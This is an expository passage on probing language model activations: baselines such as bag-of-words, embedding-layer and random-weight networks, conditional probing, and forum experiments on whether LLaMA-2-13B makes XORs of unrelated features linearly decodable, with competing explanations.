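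To find out whether a model has computed a feature, a researcher needs a probe that can't compute the feature by itself. A probe with just two hidden units can compute XOR. One unit computes a + b, and the other computes a + b − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Subtracting twice the second from the first gives a⊕b for all four combinations of a and b, so this probe would score 100% on a model that represented only a and b. The MLP in the model's next layer could do the same with two of its own units, so a model can use an XOR that isn't linearly decodable in the layer before.

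## Could the label be read from the text or from an untrained network?

A linear probe that can neither memorise labels nor compute the feature may still score well because the label can be predicted from the words in the text. Researchers test how much of the score depends on the trained model by training a second classifier on inputs that involve less of the model's computation, such as word counts, its input embeddings, or the activations of a network with random weights.

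### Counting words

The cheapest baseline doesn't use the model at all. A bag-of-words classifier turns each text into a list of counts, one for each word in the vocabulary, and fits a logistic regression to them. Researchers often replace the raw counts with TF-IDF weights, which give more weight to rare words:

weight = (occurrences of the word in the text) × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

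A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero, because log 1 = 0. The comparison is fair only if the classifier uses the same training and test sentences as the probe.

If the bag-of-words classifier matches the probe, individual words are enough to predict the label, and the probe's score is no evidence that the model combined them. This can happen even when the label seems to require knowledge. Suppose a data set of statements like "The city of Turin is in Italy" covers ten countries. India has 30% of the cities, and the other nine countries share the rest equally. Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong country drawn at random from the other nine. India then appears in 30% of the true statements but only about 8% of the false ones. A rule that labels a statement true only if it mentions India gets 30% of the true statements and 92% of the false ones right,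 so it scores 61% without any knowledge of geography. Making each country appear as often in true statements as in false ones removes this advantage.

A word-count classifier can't capture how words combine. In the example with "Alice" and "not", the counts of those two words are a and b, so the classifier can't beat the 75% OR baseline on a balanced XOR. It also can't use similarities between words. If "Turin" appears in its training data but "Milan" doesn't, it learns nothing about "Milan", but a probe may label both correctly if the model gives them similar vectors.

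Kokot and Poelman included TF-IDF baselines in their study of yes/no questions and questions such as "When are you coming?". They probed Glot500-m, a multilingual model, by averaging the activations over all tokens in a question. The table shows the best TF-IDF classifier and the probe from the best layer for each language:

| Language | TF-IDF | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 64.1% | 82.6% | +18.5 |
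| English | 83.6% | 97.3% | +13.7 |
| Indonesian | 67.3% | 80.9% | +13.6 |
| Russian | 86.4% | 97.3% | +10.9 |
| Finnish | 87.2% | 94.5% | +7.3 |
| Korean | 73.6% | 76.4% | +2.8 |
| Arabic | 97.4% | 85.7% | −11.7 |

Arabic has an explicit particle for yes/no questions, so a classifier can find most of them by looking for one word. The Arabic probe scored higher than the Indonesian one, but only the Indonesian score is evidence that the model contributes something. The Korean difference is too small to interpret because the test set had only about 140 questions, which gives a score near 75% a standard error of almost four points.

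Even the large differences don't establish that the model computed the type of question. The probes had a hidden layer, so they may have computed part of it themselves. In Japanese, both kinds of question can end in the same particle, but only one kind contains a word like "when". A complete list of question words would therefore largely be enough to tell them apart. With only about 930 training questions, the TF-IDF classifier may have done badly because some of these words appeared too rarely, while the model already had useful vectors for them.

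### The embedding layer and earlier layers

To test whether a probe's accuracy comes from the learned word vectors or from later processing, a researcher can train the same probe on the embedding layer (layer 0), which holds the tokens' vectors before any attention or MLP has changed them. If the probe does equally well there, the later layers have not made the label easier to read.

How much the later layers add depends on the task. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, trained probes with one hidden layer on ELMo. Part-of-speech accuracy was 92% on the word vectors and 93% on the next layer. For the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, accuracy rose from 37% to 84%. A probe that scores 93% on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence of computation than one that scores 84% on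 grammatical dependencies.

If a label describes a whole sentence, the researcher should average the starting vectors of all its tokens, because the full stop has the same starting vector in every sentence.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) tested whether a linear probe on models that answer questions about video could tell if the frames shown so far contained the evidence needed for an answer. The main probe read the last token of the prompt. For a given question, the starting vector of that token is the same whatever the video shows, so the paper also probed the starting vectors of the video frames as a baseline. On clips from one data set, Oops!, the baseline probe reached an AUROC of 0.654 and the main probe reached 0.874. The model's layers therefore account for a margin of 0.22, whereas a comparison with chance would suggest 0.37.

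They also found a shortcut outside the model. When all the examples without evidence came from before the evidence in the video, elapsed time predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.950. When they took such examples from both before and after the evidence, the AUROC fell to 0.527. No baseline built from the model's own vectors would have revealed this fault.

Training also shapes the embedding layer, so subtracting that layer's probe score leaves out some of what the model learned. If training has given European cities similar vectors, a probe for "mentions a European city" may do as well on the embedding layer as on any later layer. Equal scores would show that the later layers are unnecessary for this label, even though the model has learned some geography.

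Researchers can use any earlier layer as a baseline in the same way. A higher score at layer 12 than at layer 10 suggests that layers 11 and 12 made the feature easier to read. A tie doesn't rule out that the model computes the feature, because layer 8 may have computed it and the residual stream may have carried it forward.

### Why untrained networks do well

A network with random weights can serve as a baseline that contains nothing the model learned. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained and random recurrent networks, the kind that preceded transformers. Networks trained to predict words gave the best results on syntactic labels. Frozen networks with random weights also did strikingly well when the probe had plenty of training data, but not when it had less.

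A random network does well because it preserves the identity of the words. It gives each token a random starting vector, but the same token gets the same vector every time. If a researcher averages these vectors over a text of n tokens, she gets

h = (1/n) Σ count(v) · e(v)

where e(v) is the vector of token v and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A linear probe with weights w then computes

w · h = (1/n) Σ count(v) · [w · e(v)]

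which is a bag-of-words classifier with a score of w · e(v) for each word. Random vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent as long as there are no more of them than each vector has numbers. With 768 numbers per vector, as in the standard version of BERT, the probe can therefore give any score it needs to each of 768 different words. With a larger vocabulary it has to compromise, but it can still favour the words that matter most.

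The transformer's layers don't erase this information. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the token's own vector stays in the sum. Attention with small random weights spreads almost evenly over the available positions, so it adds a rough average of the other tokens to the vector at the full stop. The random MLPs then distort this mixture but don't destroy it.

A probe needs more data on a random network because the network's vectors for "Turin" and "Milan" are no more alike than those of any other two words, so the probe has to learn each word's label separately. Researchers who compare trained and random networks should therefore report scores for several training set sizes. If a probe needs 100 examples on the trained network and 10,000 on the random one, training has made the label easier to learn, even if both probes eventually reach the same accuracy.

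### Building a random network

A random baseline can keep more or less of the original model:

| Change to the weights | What the baseline keeps |
|---|---|
| Draw every weight again | The architecture |
| Draw every weight again except the embeddings | The architecture and the learned word vectors |
| Go back to the weights from before training | The architecture and the original scale of the weights |
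| Shuffle the trained weights | The architecture and the exact set of trained values |

Training can change the size of the weights, and with it how much each layer adds to the residual stream. A randomized copy is therefore a closer match for the trained model if its weights have the same scale. Shuffling the trained weights preserves their scale. New random weights can also match it if the researcher gives them the mean and variance of the trained ones.

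*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists further options, including a random rotation of the activations. Rotation is no use for linear probes, because the probe's weights can rotate with the activations and give exactly the same predictions. It is better suited to testing claims about individual neurons.

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the many comparisons they made. Running a probe on an untrained network tests the probing method in a similar way.

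Because one random network may be unusually good or bad, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends drawing many and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained model) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, just under 0.01. With 20, it is 1/21, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

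The paper applies this test to three probes. The first was a linear probe that predicted whether a film review was positive from BERT's activations, averaged over each text. It beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but no layer's score was statistically distinguishable from the scores of probes on 100 networks with random weights. This is plausible because a probe on averaged random vectors is a bag-of-words classifier, and words like "terrible" are strong evidence of whether a review is positive. However, the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, and the experiment used only 1,000 sentences, so a larger one might have found a real difference.

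For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers scored significantly above the random networks. The paper notes that the other layers still contain this information. Much of it is already in the token vectors, and random layers pass it on.

The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, an open language model. At the embedding layer, the probe had an R² of about 0.45, meaning that it predicted about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. The random networks in this test kept the trained embeddings, and their R² had dropped to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

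That number measures how far the trained score lies outside the spread of the random scores, not the size of the improvement. If 100 random networks give nearly identical results, even a small improvement can be many standard deviations away. The difference in R² is a better guide to how much the layers added. Because every random network kept the trained embeddings, the test couldn't show how much geography the model had learned in the embeddings.

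### Random networks and sparse autoencoders

If random networks succeed because of word identity, they should fail when a word no longer has a consistent vector. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using sparse autoencoders instead of probes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few units, called latents, chosen from a very large set. Training it requires no labels, and researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one concept.

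Heap and co-workers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of those models. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from passages that activated it. Using only that explanation, it then judged whether the words marked in other passages were the ones that activated the latent. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, but the random networks scored lower for the smallest models.

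A control experiment kept the trained weights but replaced each token's vector with new random numbers every time the token occurred. The latents' explainability scores fell to near chance, below those from a random network that gave each token the same vector every time.

The latents fit this account. One latent in a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automatic explanation was that it responded to nouns for people or entities with authority, but the passages had only the token in common. In the trained network, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random networks still responded to only one or a few. The explanation scores did not reflect this difference.

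Results on language may not carry over to other data. Heap and colleagues mention earlier experiments on chess, where sparse autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. A chess feature such as a knight fork depends on the positions of several pieces, so it can't be identified from a single token. Random networks are likely to be stronger baselines for labels that can be predicted from individual words than for labels that depend on how words combine.

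### Usable information

The comparisons so far subtract the score of a probe trained on a baseline from the score of a probe trained on the activations. This can hide what the model adds if the two probes succeed on different examples. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposed giving the baseline to both probes and the activations to only one. The method builds on a measure of information that accounts for the probe's limits.

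Choose a family of probes V, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y when the best probe in this family can read R is

H(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ p(correct label) that any probe in V can reach

The usable information about a label Y in a representation R is H(Y) − H(Y | R), where H(Y) is the probe's uncertainty about Y with no input and H(Y | R) is its uncertainty given R. If the probe family V contained every possible function, this would be ordinary mutual information, which no processing can increase. When V is limited, processing can increase usable information, so a language model can make information already in the sentence usable to the probe.

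Conditional probing measures how much usable information the activations R add to a baseline B:

gain = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, R)

In practice, the researcher trains one probe on B alone and another on B and R joined into one vector, then subtracts the second cross-entropy from the first. The exact gain can't be negative, because the second probe would do as well as the first if its weights on R were zero.

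### A worked example

Suppose that half the words in a data set are nouns and half are verbs. Of all the words, 80% can only be one or the other, such as "city". The remaining 20% are ambiguous, such as "walk", and are equally often nouns and verbs. Let the baseline B indicate the part of speech of the unambiguous words only, and let the activation R indicate it for the ambiguous words only:

| Words | Share | B | R |
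|---|---|---|---|
| Always nouns | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Always verbs | 40% | −1 | 0 |
| Ambiguous, used as nouns | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Ambiguous, used as verbs | 10% | 0 | −1 |

A linear probe on B can be practically certain about the unambiguous words, but it has to guess on the ambiguous ones, at a cost of one bit each. Its average cost is therefore 0.2 bits, and its accuracy is 80% plus half of 20%. A probe on R has the opposite problem. A probe on both can add the two numbers and look at the sign:

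| Input to the probe | Uncertainty left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2 bits | 90% |
| R | 0.8 bits | 60% |
| B and R | 0 bits | 100% |

The gain is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 bits, which is all the uncertainty that the baseline left, so the model has resolved every ambiguous word. Subtracting the accuracies hides this. It gives −30 points, as if the model had made the part of speech harder to find, because the activation no longer contains the information needed to label the easy cases.

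When the entropies are exact, the subtraction can underestimate the gain but never overestimate it. The subtraction gives H(Y | B) − H(Y | R) bits, and the gain exceeds this by H(Y | R) − H(Y | B, R), which can't be negative. In the example, the subtraction gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 bits, and the gain is 0.8 bits higher, at 0.2 bits. The two are equal only when B adds no information about Y beyond what R provides.

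Hewitt and colleagues used this method to settle a question left open by the work on control tasks, where ELMo's first layer had seemed slightly better than its second for parts of speech. With the word vectors as the baseline, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the difference. In RoBERTa, a transformer related to BERT, conditional probing showed that the apparent loss of part-of-speech information in the later layers involved only information already available in the word vectors. For sentiment and for the names of people and places, both methods showed the same trend across RoBERTa's layers.

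These estimates also contain some error. The exact gain can't be smaller than the simple subtraction, but for sentiment in ELMo's first layer, the estimated gain was 0.17 bits and the subtraction gave 0.18. Probes are trained on limited data, and the second probe, which reads B and R together, has more weights to overfit. Differences of 0.01 bits in such experiments are therefore too small to interpret.

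### Conditional probing on XOR

Conditional probing also handles XOR, where selectivity fails. Let B be the true values of a and b. On balanced data, a linear probe on B leaves the full bit of uncertainty about a⊕b. If the activations contain only directions for a and b, adding them to the probe's input gives zero gain. If they also contain a clean direction for a AND b, the second probe can predict XOR perfectly, and the gain is one bit. On unbalanced data, the gain excludes whatever the first probe can already predict from a and b.

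A positive gain still doesn't show that training produced the interaction. A single MLP unit with arbitrary weights might compute max(0, 0.8a + 0.5b − 0.6). It outputs 0 when neither feature is present, 0.2 for a alone, 0 for b alone and 0.7 for both. Its interaction is 0.7 − 0.2 − 0 + 0 = 0.5, which is enough to make XOR linearly decodable. An untrained transformer has thousands of such units in every layer, so a probe on it may beat the OR baseline on XOR even though a bag-of-words classifier can't. For this reason, the XOR experiments on LLaMA-2-13B included probes on a copy of the model with shuffled weights.

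## Do language models make XORs of unrelated features linearly decodable?

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, posted those experiments on LessWrong in January 2024. He had expected them to prove Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wrong. The two had been discussing a DeepMind paper in which researchers added the word "banana" or "shed" to the end of each prompt and found that some probes learned to detect the added word. Shah's explanation required the model to have a direction for whether exactly one of the words "true" and "banana" was in the prompt, which is an XOR. Marks saw no reason for a language model to compute that.

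Marks generalized the idea into a claim he called the "representation of arbitrary XORs", or RAX. In its strongest form, RAX is the claim that whenever a language model linearly represents two features, it also linearly represents their XOR, even if the model has no use for the XOR. For example, a model that represents "has positive sentiment" and "is about soccer" in layer 5 might represent their XOR in layer 6. Marks counted a feature as linearly represented if an accurate linear probe for it exists, so RAX is about what can be decoded, not what the model uses.

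Shah had claimed only that the XOR was present in the case his team had studied. He guessed that XORs would turn up in other natural settings, but he did not expect them for every pair of features. He could see a benefit, since directions for a, b and a⊕b together let later layers read off any Boolean function of a and b, but a third direction takes up space that the model may need for something else. The DeepMind prompts may also have been a special case. When a statement is followed by "Yes" or "No", the answer is correct if and only if exactly one of "the statement is true" and "the answer is No" holds, so computing that XOR would help the model identify correct answers.

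### Why the claim can't hold without limit

If a⊕b counts as a feature, the claim applies to it too, and the model must also represent (a⊕b)⊕c. Ten basic features would give 1,013 XORs of two or more of them, and each additional feature would roughly double that number. Marks thought most people would find this a shocking amount of extra content.

A participant in the forum discussion proved that a model has no room for it. Suppose that N basic features occur in all 2ᴺ combinations, and that linear probes can decode the XOR of every subset of them from an activation with d numbers. Then

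d + 1 ≥ 2^(N/2)

The proof uses a table with a row for each combination of feature values and a column for each XOR. Each entry is +1 if the XOR is true and −1 if it is false. Decoding every XOR requires a vector for each row (the activation, with an extra 1 for the probe's constant) and a vector for each column (the probe's weights and constant), such that their dot product always has the same sign as the table entry. Forster proved that these vectors need at least as many entries as the number of rows divided by the table's spectral norm, which is the most that the table, used as a matrix, can stretch a vector. Here the table has 2ᴺ rows and a spectral norm of 2^(N/2), so the vectors need at least 2^(N/2) entries.

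A LLaMA-2-13B activation has 5,120 numbers, so the inequality allows at most 24 basic features. Language models surely represent more than that, so the claim can't be true of XORs of every size. XORs of pairs need far fewer directions. A hundred features have 4,950 pairs, so 5,120 dimensions are enough to give every feature and every pair its own direction.

### Alice, Bob and the cities

Marks had built the plain and negated city statements for earlier work on how models represent truth. He put "Alice:" in front of half the plain statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each name therefore appears with "not" in 750 of the 3,000 sentences and without it in another 750, so the right OR baseline is 75%.

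The pairing also keeps the choice of cities from helping the probe. A statement and its negation start with the same name and mention the same city and country, but they have opposite labels for "Alice XOR not".

He took the activations at the final full stop after layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B and trained the probes on 80% of the sentences. He had used layer 14 in his earlier work, so he had not picked it out of 40 layers for its XOR scores.

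The probe for "Alice XOR not" scored close to 100% on 600 test sentences. This is more than 12 standard errors above the OR baseline, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Probes could also decode the XOR of "not" and "is true", but that is weaker evidence that models make XORs of unrelated features linearly decodable. Unlike "Alice XOR not", this XOR has a meaning that would help a model judge the statement. It is true when the statement names the city's actual country.

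### Removing "not" from the activations

In a variant of the experiment, Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated sentences from each of their activations, and did the same separately for the sentences without "not". Both groups then average zero, so a linear probe can no longer tell them apart with any accuracy.

This makes the test for XOR stricter. Suppose that a sentence's average activation is a fixed vector, plus p if it has "Alice", plus q if it has "not", plus r if it has both. The vector r is the interaction. After the subtraction, the four averages are:

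| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | p/2 | (p + r)/2 |
| Bob | −p/2 | −(p + r)/2 |

If r is zero, the two columns are identical. The probe gets the same input for "Alice" with "not" as for "Alice" without it, although the XOR labels differ, so it can do no better than chance. The subtraction removes the "not" direction that an "a or b" probe relies on, so the baseline drops from 75% to about 50%.

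Probes still decoded "Alice XOR not" with good accuracy. To do so, a probe must give a high output for p/2 and a low one for (p + r)/2, which is possible only if p and p + r point in different directions. So the difference between Alice sentences and Bob sentences must point in a different direction when the sentences contain "not".

Marks tried two more set-ups. In one, he put "Alice" or "Bob" at the end of the sentence and read the activation at that word. In the other, he had a LLaMA model generate random text, added "true" or "false", then added "banana" or "shed", and probed for the XOR of "true" and "banana". In every case he looked at, he found probes with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on the XOR.

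However, the XORs accounted for little of the variation in the activations. Principal component analysis orders directions by how much the activations vary along them. In the city data, "not" lay along the first direction and "Alice" along the third, but "Alice XOR not" began to appear only from about the sixth.

### The shuffled model

To test whether the architecture alone makes XORs decodable, Marks made a copy of LLaMA-2-13B in which he permuted each weight matrix along its last dimension, and he repeated the probing on the copy:

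| Feature | Trained model | Shuffled model |
|---|---|---|
| "Alice" | Decodable | Decodable |
| "not" | Decodable | Decodable |
| "Alice XOR not" | Almost perfect | No better than 75% |
| Statement is true | Decodable | Not decodable |

The argument for the XOR result depends on comparing the trained model with the shuffled one. Both have the same architecture and receive the same sentences. In both, a probe can read the two words and has about the same ability to memorise. If the shuffled model had also scored close to 100%, the trained model's score would not have been evidence of anything learned in training. But the shuffled model didn't get past the OR baseline, so the trained model's roughly 25 points above that baseline seem to come from what it learned.

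That inference has a gap, because the shuffled model may also represent the two words more weakly at the full stop. Attention with shuffled weights probably mixes the words of a sentence fairly evenly, so "not" contributes only a small part of the vector there, whereas trained attention can pick it out. When signals are weak, their interaction is roughly proportional to the product of their strengths, so if "Alice" and "not" are each ten times weaker, the interaction is about a hundred times weaker. It may then be too small to detect among the differences between cities, even though a probe can still read each word separately.

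One participant in the discussion sent artificial features through ten random MLP layers and tried to decode their XORs. He succeeded when the input contained many copies of each feature, but not when it contained only one. A random network can therefore make XORs decodable under some conditions, and the conditions in Marks's shuffled model may have been unfavourable.

Marks also describes only one shuffled copy. The formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a p-value of at least 1/2 for a comparison with a single random network. A gap of 25 points is unlikely to be due to chance in one shuffle, but testing a few more copies would have shown whether it was.

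Another participant objected to the comparison itself, arguing that training rewards activations that serve many different predictions with few further nonlinear steps. Such general-purpose activations might well make XORs decodable, and nobody would expect a random network to have them. If so, the shuffled model rules out that decodable XORs are an accident of the architecture, but they could still be a by-product of training that the model never needed. This seems right, and it doesn't conflict with the result. "Alice XOR not" goes beyond the baselines that Marks tried, so the trained model's own processing made it decodable, though the comparison doesn't show why.

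The same participant predicted that XOR probes would do worse before layer 14, where the model has had fewer layers to build general representations. A drop alone would prove little, because it is expected under every account, given that the full stop's starting vector contains nothing about the sentence. It would be more informative to know whether the XOR becomes decodable at the same layer as "Alice" and "not" or several layers later.

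### Scores below 50%

Some probes on the shuffled model scored below 50%, which Marks attributed to an uneven train-test split. Every claim about a city appears once in its original form and once negated, so exactly half of the statements about each country are true. A country with more true than false statements in the training set must therefore have more false than true ones in the test set.

The same thing can happen with single claims. If Marks split the plain and the negated statements independently, about four in five test sentences had their counterpart in the training data, with the opposite truth and XOR labels. A probe that had memorised the city and country would get these sentences wrong.

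This dependence between training and test data pushes scores down, so it can't have produced the trained model's near-perfect XOR scores. But in the shuffled model, it could have hidden a weak interaction that would otherwise have lifted the XOR score slightly above 75%.

Marks then reran the probes on 10,000 inputs. Each consisted of generated text, followed by either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". If 80% of these were used for training, a probe would have 8,000 examples for its 5,121 parameters, while the city probes had 2,400 examples. He saw the rerun mainly as a check that scores far below 50% disappear with more data.

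Marks was surprised at how poorly probes decoded "true" and "false" on the new inputs, though he thought it understandable because he read the activation one token later. The arbitrary-XOR claim applies only to pairs in which both features are decodable. The baseline also changes, because a probe that can read only "banana" scores 50% on the XOR instead of 75%. Marks concluded that a more thorough test would need features that are clearly decodable and don't depend on a single token.

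### A model where the XOR was hard to find

One commenter ran such a test on an unnamed internal model. He took 100,000 Amazon product reviews, put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of each as Marks had done, and probed for the XOR of "Alice" and "the review is positive". Probes scored over 90% on each feature, but their accuracy on the XOR varied by layer and never exceeded 75%. He said he had low confidence in the result. Marks considered trying the same reviews on LLaMA-2-13B but posted no result in the discussion.

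A score of 75% is above the OR baseline here. The baseline would be 75% if the probe classified both features perfectly, but it can't do that for sentiment. Suppose it always gets the name right and gets the sentiment right 90% of the time. An "a or b" probe answers "true" for every Alice review, which is correct for half of them. For Bob reviews, its answer depends on the sentiment, so it is correct 90% of the time. Overall it scores 70%. A probe that could combine the two features freely would score 90%.

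On these assumptions, 75% is slightly better than the baseline and far below what a probe could reach with a clean XOR direction. The model may contain a weak interaction between name and sentiment, or choosing the best of many layers may have raised the score a little by chance. Either way, the accuracy is well below the near-perfect scores on LLaMA-2-13B, and it counts against the claim that the XOR of any two decodable features is decodable.

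The two experiments differ in too many ways to say what caused this. They used different models, and the reviews vary in length and subject, while the city sentences all follow one pattern. Another reader had suspected that XORs were decodable only because Marks's texts were so short and uniform. In Pythia-70m, a far smaller model, XOR probes exceeded 75% accuracy only at the last layer.

### How much do a few pairs show?

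Shah questioned whether the features in the main experiment were unrelated. The word "not" reverses the meaning of whatever it applies to, so a model might sensibly compute the XOR of "not" with many other features and use only some of the results. Marks agreed this was a reasonable hypothesis. He considered "true XOR banana", which has no obvious purpose, a better example of a useless XOR. The best evidence for *arbitrary* XORs therefore comes from pairs of single words placed after random text, which is a narrow basis for a claim about every feature in a language model.

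*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that evidence of a linear representation for one feature doesn't justify assuming one for another. The same is true of XORs. Suppose only 55% of all feature pairs in LLaMA-2-13B had a decodable XOR. If Marks had drawn five pairs at random, he would still have had a 5% chance of finding a decodable XOR for every one, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. He instead chose features that were easy to put into a text, and such features may be unusually prominent in the activations.

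The evidence is also limited to forum posts about a model from 2023. Marks published his code and data sets, so the tests would be easy to repeat, but apparently no one has published a replication on a language model from 2025 or 2026.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) cites Marks's finding and reports decodable XORs in a toy network trained on ANDs of its inputs. This makes it more plausible that XORs can appear in a network that wasn't trained to compute them, but we can't infer from a toy network how common they are in language models.

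*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained truth probes on simple statements without "not" and tested them on the negated versions. Probes in the middle layers ranked the negated statements correctly, but in layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, meaning that the probes ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. These early-layer probes had evidently found a direction for whether the statement would be true without its "not", which is the XOR of "is true" and "contains not". So an XOR with "not" was easy to decode in the early layers of these models too, but a model needs this XOR to process the sentence. Nobody in this line of work has yet tested a pair of unrelated features, such as "true" and "banana", on a current model.

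## Why would a model contain XORs it has no use for?

There are two kinds of explanation for decodable XORs. In by-product accounts, training never rewarded the XOR itself, which is a side effect of how the network encodes or processes a and b. In usefulness accounts, training did reward the XOR, because later layers can use it. Both can be right about different XORs in the same model, as Shah expected. He thought that some XORs are useful enough for a model to learn them for that reason, and that the rest are incidental.

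The accounts differ most clearly in what should happen when a researcher removes an XOR from the activations. The model's output should barely change if the XOR is a by-product, but the model should get worse at something if the XOR is useful.

We can't tell from an XOR's low salience whether it is a side effect or useful to the model. A side effect should have low salience, but a useful XOR may too, because training gives more of the network's limited resources to the features that improve its predictions most.

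### Interference between features

One possible explanation is that XORs are a by-product of slight differences in how the network encodes a when b is present. Even a small difference is enough for a probe to detect the XOR if it is systematic, because the probe can give it a large weight.

Attention could produce such a difference. An attention head gives each token a positive score and divides it by the total, so a higher score for one token leaves less attention for the others. Suppose one head, at the full stop, gives the name a score of 4, "not" a score of 4 and all the other tokens together a score of 8. The name then gets 4/12 (1/3) of the attention without "not" and 4/16 (1/4) with it. The head therefore copies less of the name into the full stop's activation when the sentence is negated.

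One such head can't make "Alice XOR not" decodable. It shrinks the difference between Alice and Bob sentences but doesn't change its direction, so the four combinations form a trapezoid in a plane, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

Two heads can make the XOR available to a linear probe even if neither computes anything about the combination of the name and "not". Suppose a second head always gives the name half of its attention and writes to a different direction. Along these two directions, the difference between Alice and Bob is (1/3, 1/2) without "not" and (1/4, 1/2) with it. A probe that takes the first number minus 7/12 of the second gets 1/24 without "not" and −1/24 with it. Once the probe has corrected for the shift that "not" itself causes, this change of sign gives it the XOR.

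MLP units can have a similar effect. If a unit responds to both features, its nonlinearity makes its response to one depend on whether the other is present.

On this account, XORs should become easier to decode as a network packs more features into the same heads and units. They should also weaken quickly as they combine more features. If each additional feature cuts the strength of the interaction to a tenth, a pair is a tenth as strong as a single feature and a triple is a hundredth as strong. A model could then contain many pairwise XORs without the exponential number of larger ones that worried Marks.

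### Many weak traces

Marks gave the most weight to a different by-product explanation. A model may compute many useful features that are each slightly correlated with "a and b", beyond their correlation with a and b separately. A probe could add up these weak signals to recover the interaction.

This account works only if there are many such features or the correlations are strong. Suppose that "a and b" raises each of N other features by a tenth of that feature's standard deviation, and that their remaining variation is independent. Averaging the features reduces the noise by a factor of √N. For near-perfect accuracy, the noise must be about a tenth of the signal, which requires 10,000 features, nearly twice the number of dimensions in a LLaMA-2-13B activation. If each feature rose by half a standard deviation, 400 would be enough.

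This is plausible for "Michael" and "Jordan", because the two names together identify a famous person and affect many other features. It is harder to see why hundreds of features would depend on the combination of "true" and "banana". Marks thought either version would be a bit surprising, given how accurate his probes were.

### Redundant copies

In the test with ten random MLP layers, XORs became decodable only when the input repeated its features, so chance alone might be enough to produce them when features are redundant. Each input was a vector of +1s and −1s, and each number counted as a feature. The experimenter made the features redundant by joining many copies of a shorter vector into one long vector. Each layer added its output to its input, as in a transformer.

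Copies help because they leave fewer distinct pairs to represent. For independent features that are each present half the time, the XORs of different pairs are uncorrelated. A layer with 1,000 numbers can fully account for at most 1,000 uncorrelated quantities. If its input contains 1,000 different features, there are 499,500 pairs, so linear readouts can explain at most 0.2% of the variation in an XOR on average. If the input instead contains 50 copies of each of 20 features, there are only 190 distinct pairs, and 1,000 numbers are enough to represent all their XORs.

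Features in transformers are often redundant, but the experimenter doubted that they are redundant enough to produce these XORs by chance. "Alice XOR not" also stayed at the OR baseline in the shuffled copy of LLaMA-2-13B, which suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation.

### A stock of functions for later layers

XORs may be useful to the model because, as Shah pointed out, they give later layers access to every Boolean function of a and b. Early layers may have to provide these functions before the rest of the network has determined which ones the text requires. One participant in the forum discussion compared this to reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network computes many nonlinear functions of its input and researchers train only a simple readout on top.

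He predicted from the comparison that unneeded XORs would become rarer as a model's predictions approach perfection, and when researchers compress the model by training a smaller one to imitate it. He also predicted that removing the XORs would make the model worse at learning a new task from examples in its prompt, because it can't have prepared the right combination in advance.

The main problem for explanations based on usefulness is "true XOR banana", which seems unlikely to help with any text. Training would have to reward a general process that produces many XORs, most of which the model never needs. Marks objected that this process would also need a way to stop at XORs of two basic features, which seems to require something in the network that labels features as basic. Shah replied that no separate label is necessary, because the network may use larger weights for more useful features,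 so that XORs are already weak and XORs of XORs are weaker still.

### Computing every AND with shared neurons

XORs that a network has no use for can also become decodable as a side effect of something useful it learns. Researchers have studied this in networks that use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, so a readout for one feature picks up some interference from the others.

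Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review a framework that Hänni and others introduced in 2024 for computing with such features. Its central problem, Universal-AND, is to build one MLP layer from which a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs. The layer has too few neurons (MLP units) to give each pair its own.

Hänni's group solved the problem by connecting each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and setting its threshold so that it activates only when at least two of them are present. To read "a and b", a researcher averages all the neurons connected to both. Other pairs can activate these neurons too, but this is rare when few inputs are present at once, so the average stays close to the right answer. The proof covers only very large networks. For a million inputs, the required width includes a factor of about 25 billion.

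In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a small network on Universal-AND. It had 100 inputs, exactly three of which were present at a time, and 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. He weighted the training examples so that pairs with neither, one or both inputs present counted equally. Otherwise, the network could have done well by always outputting "no".

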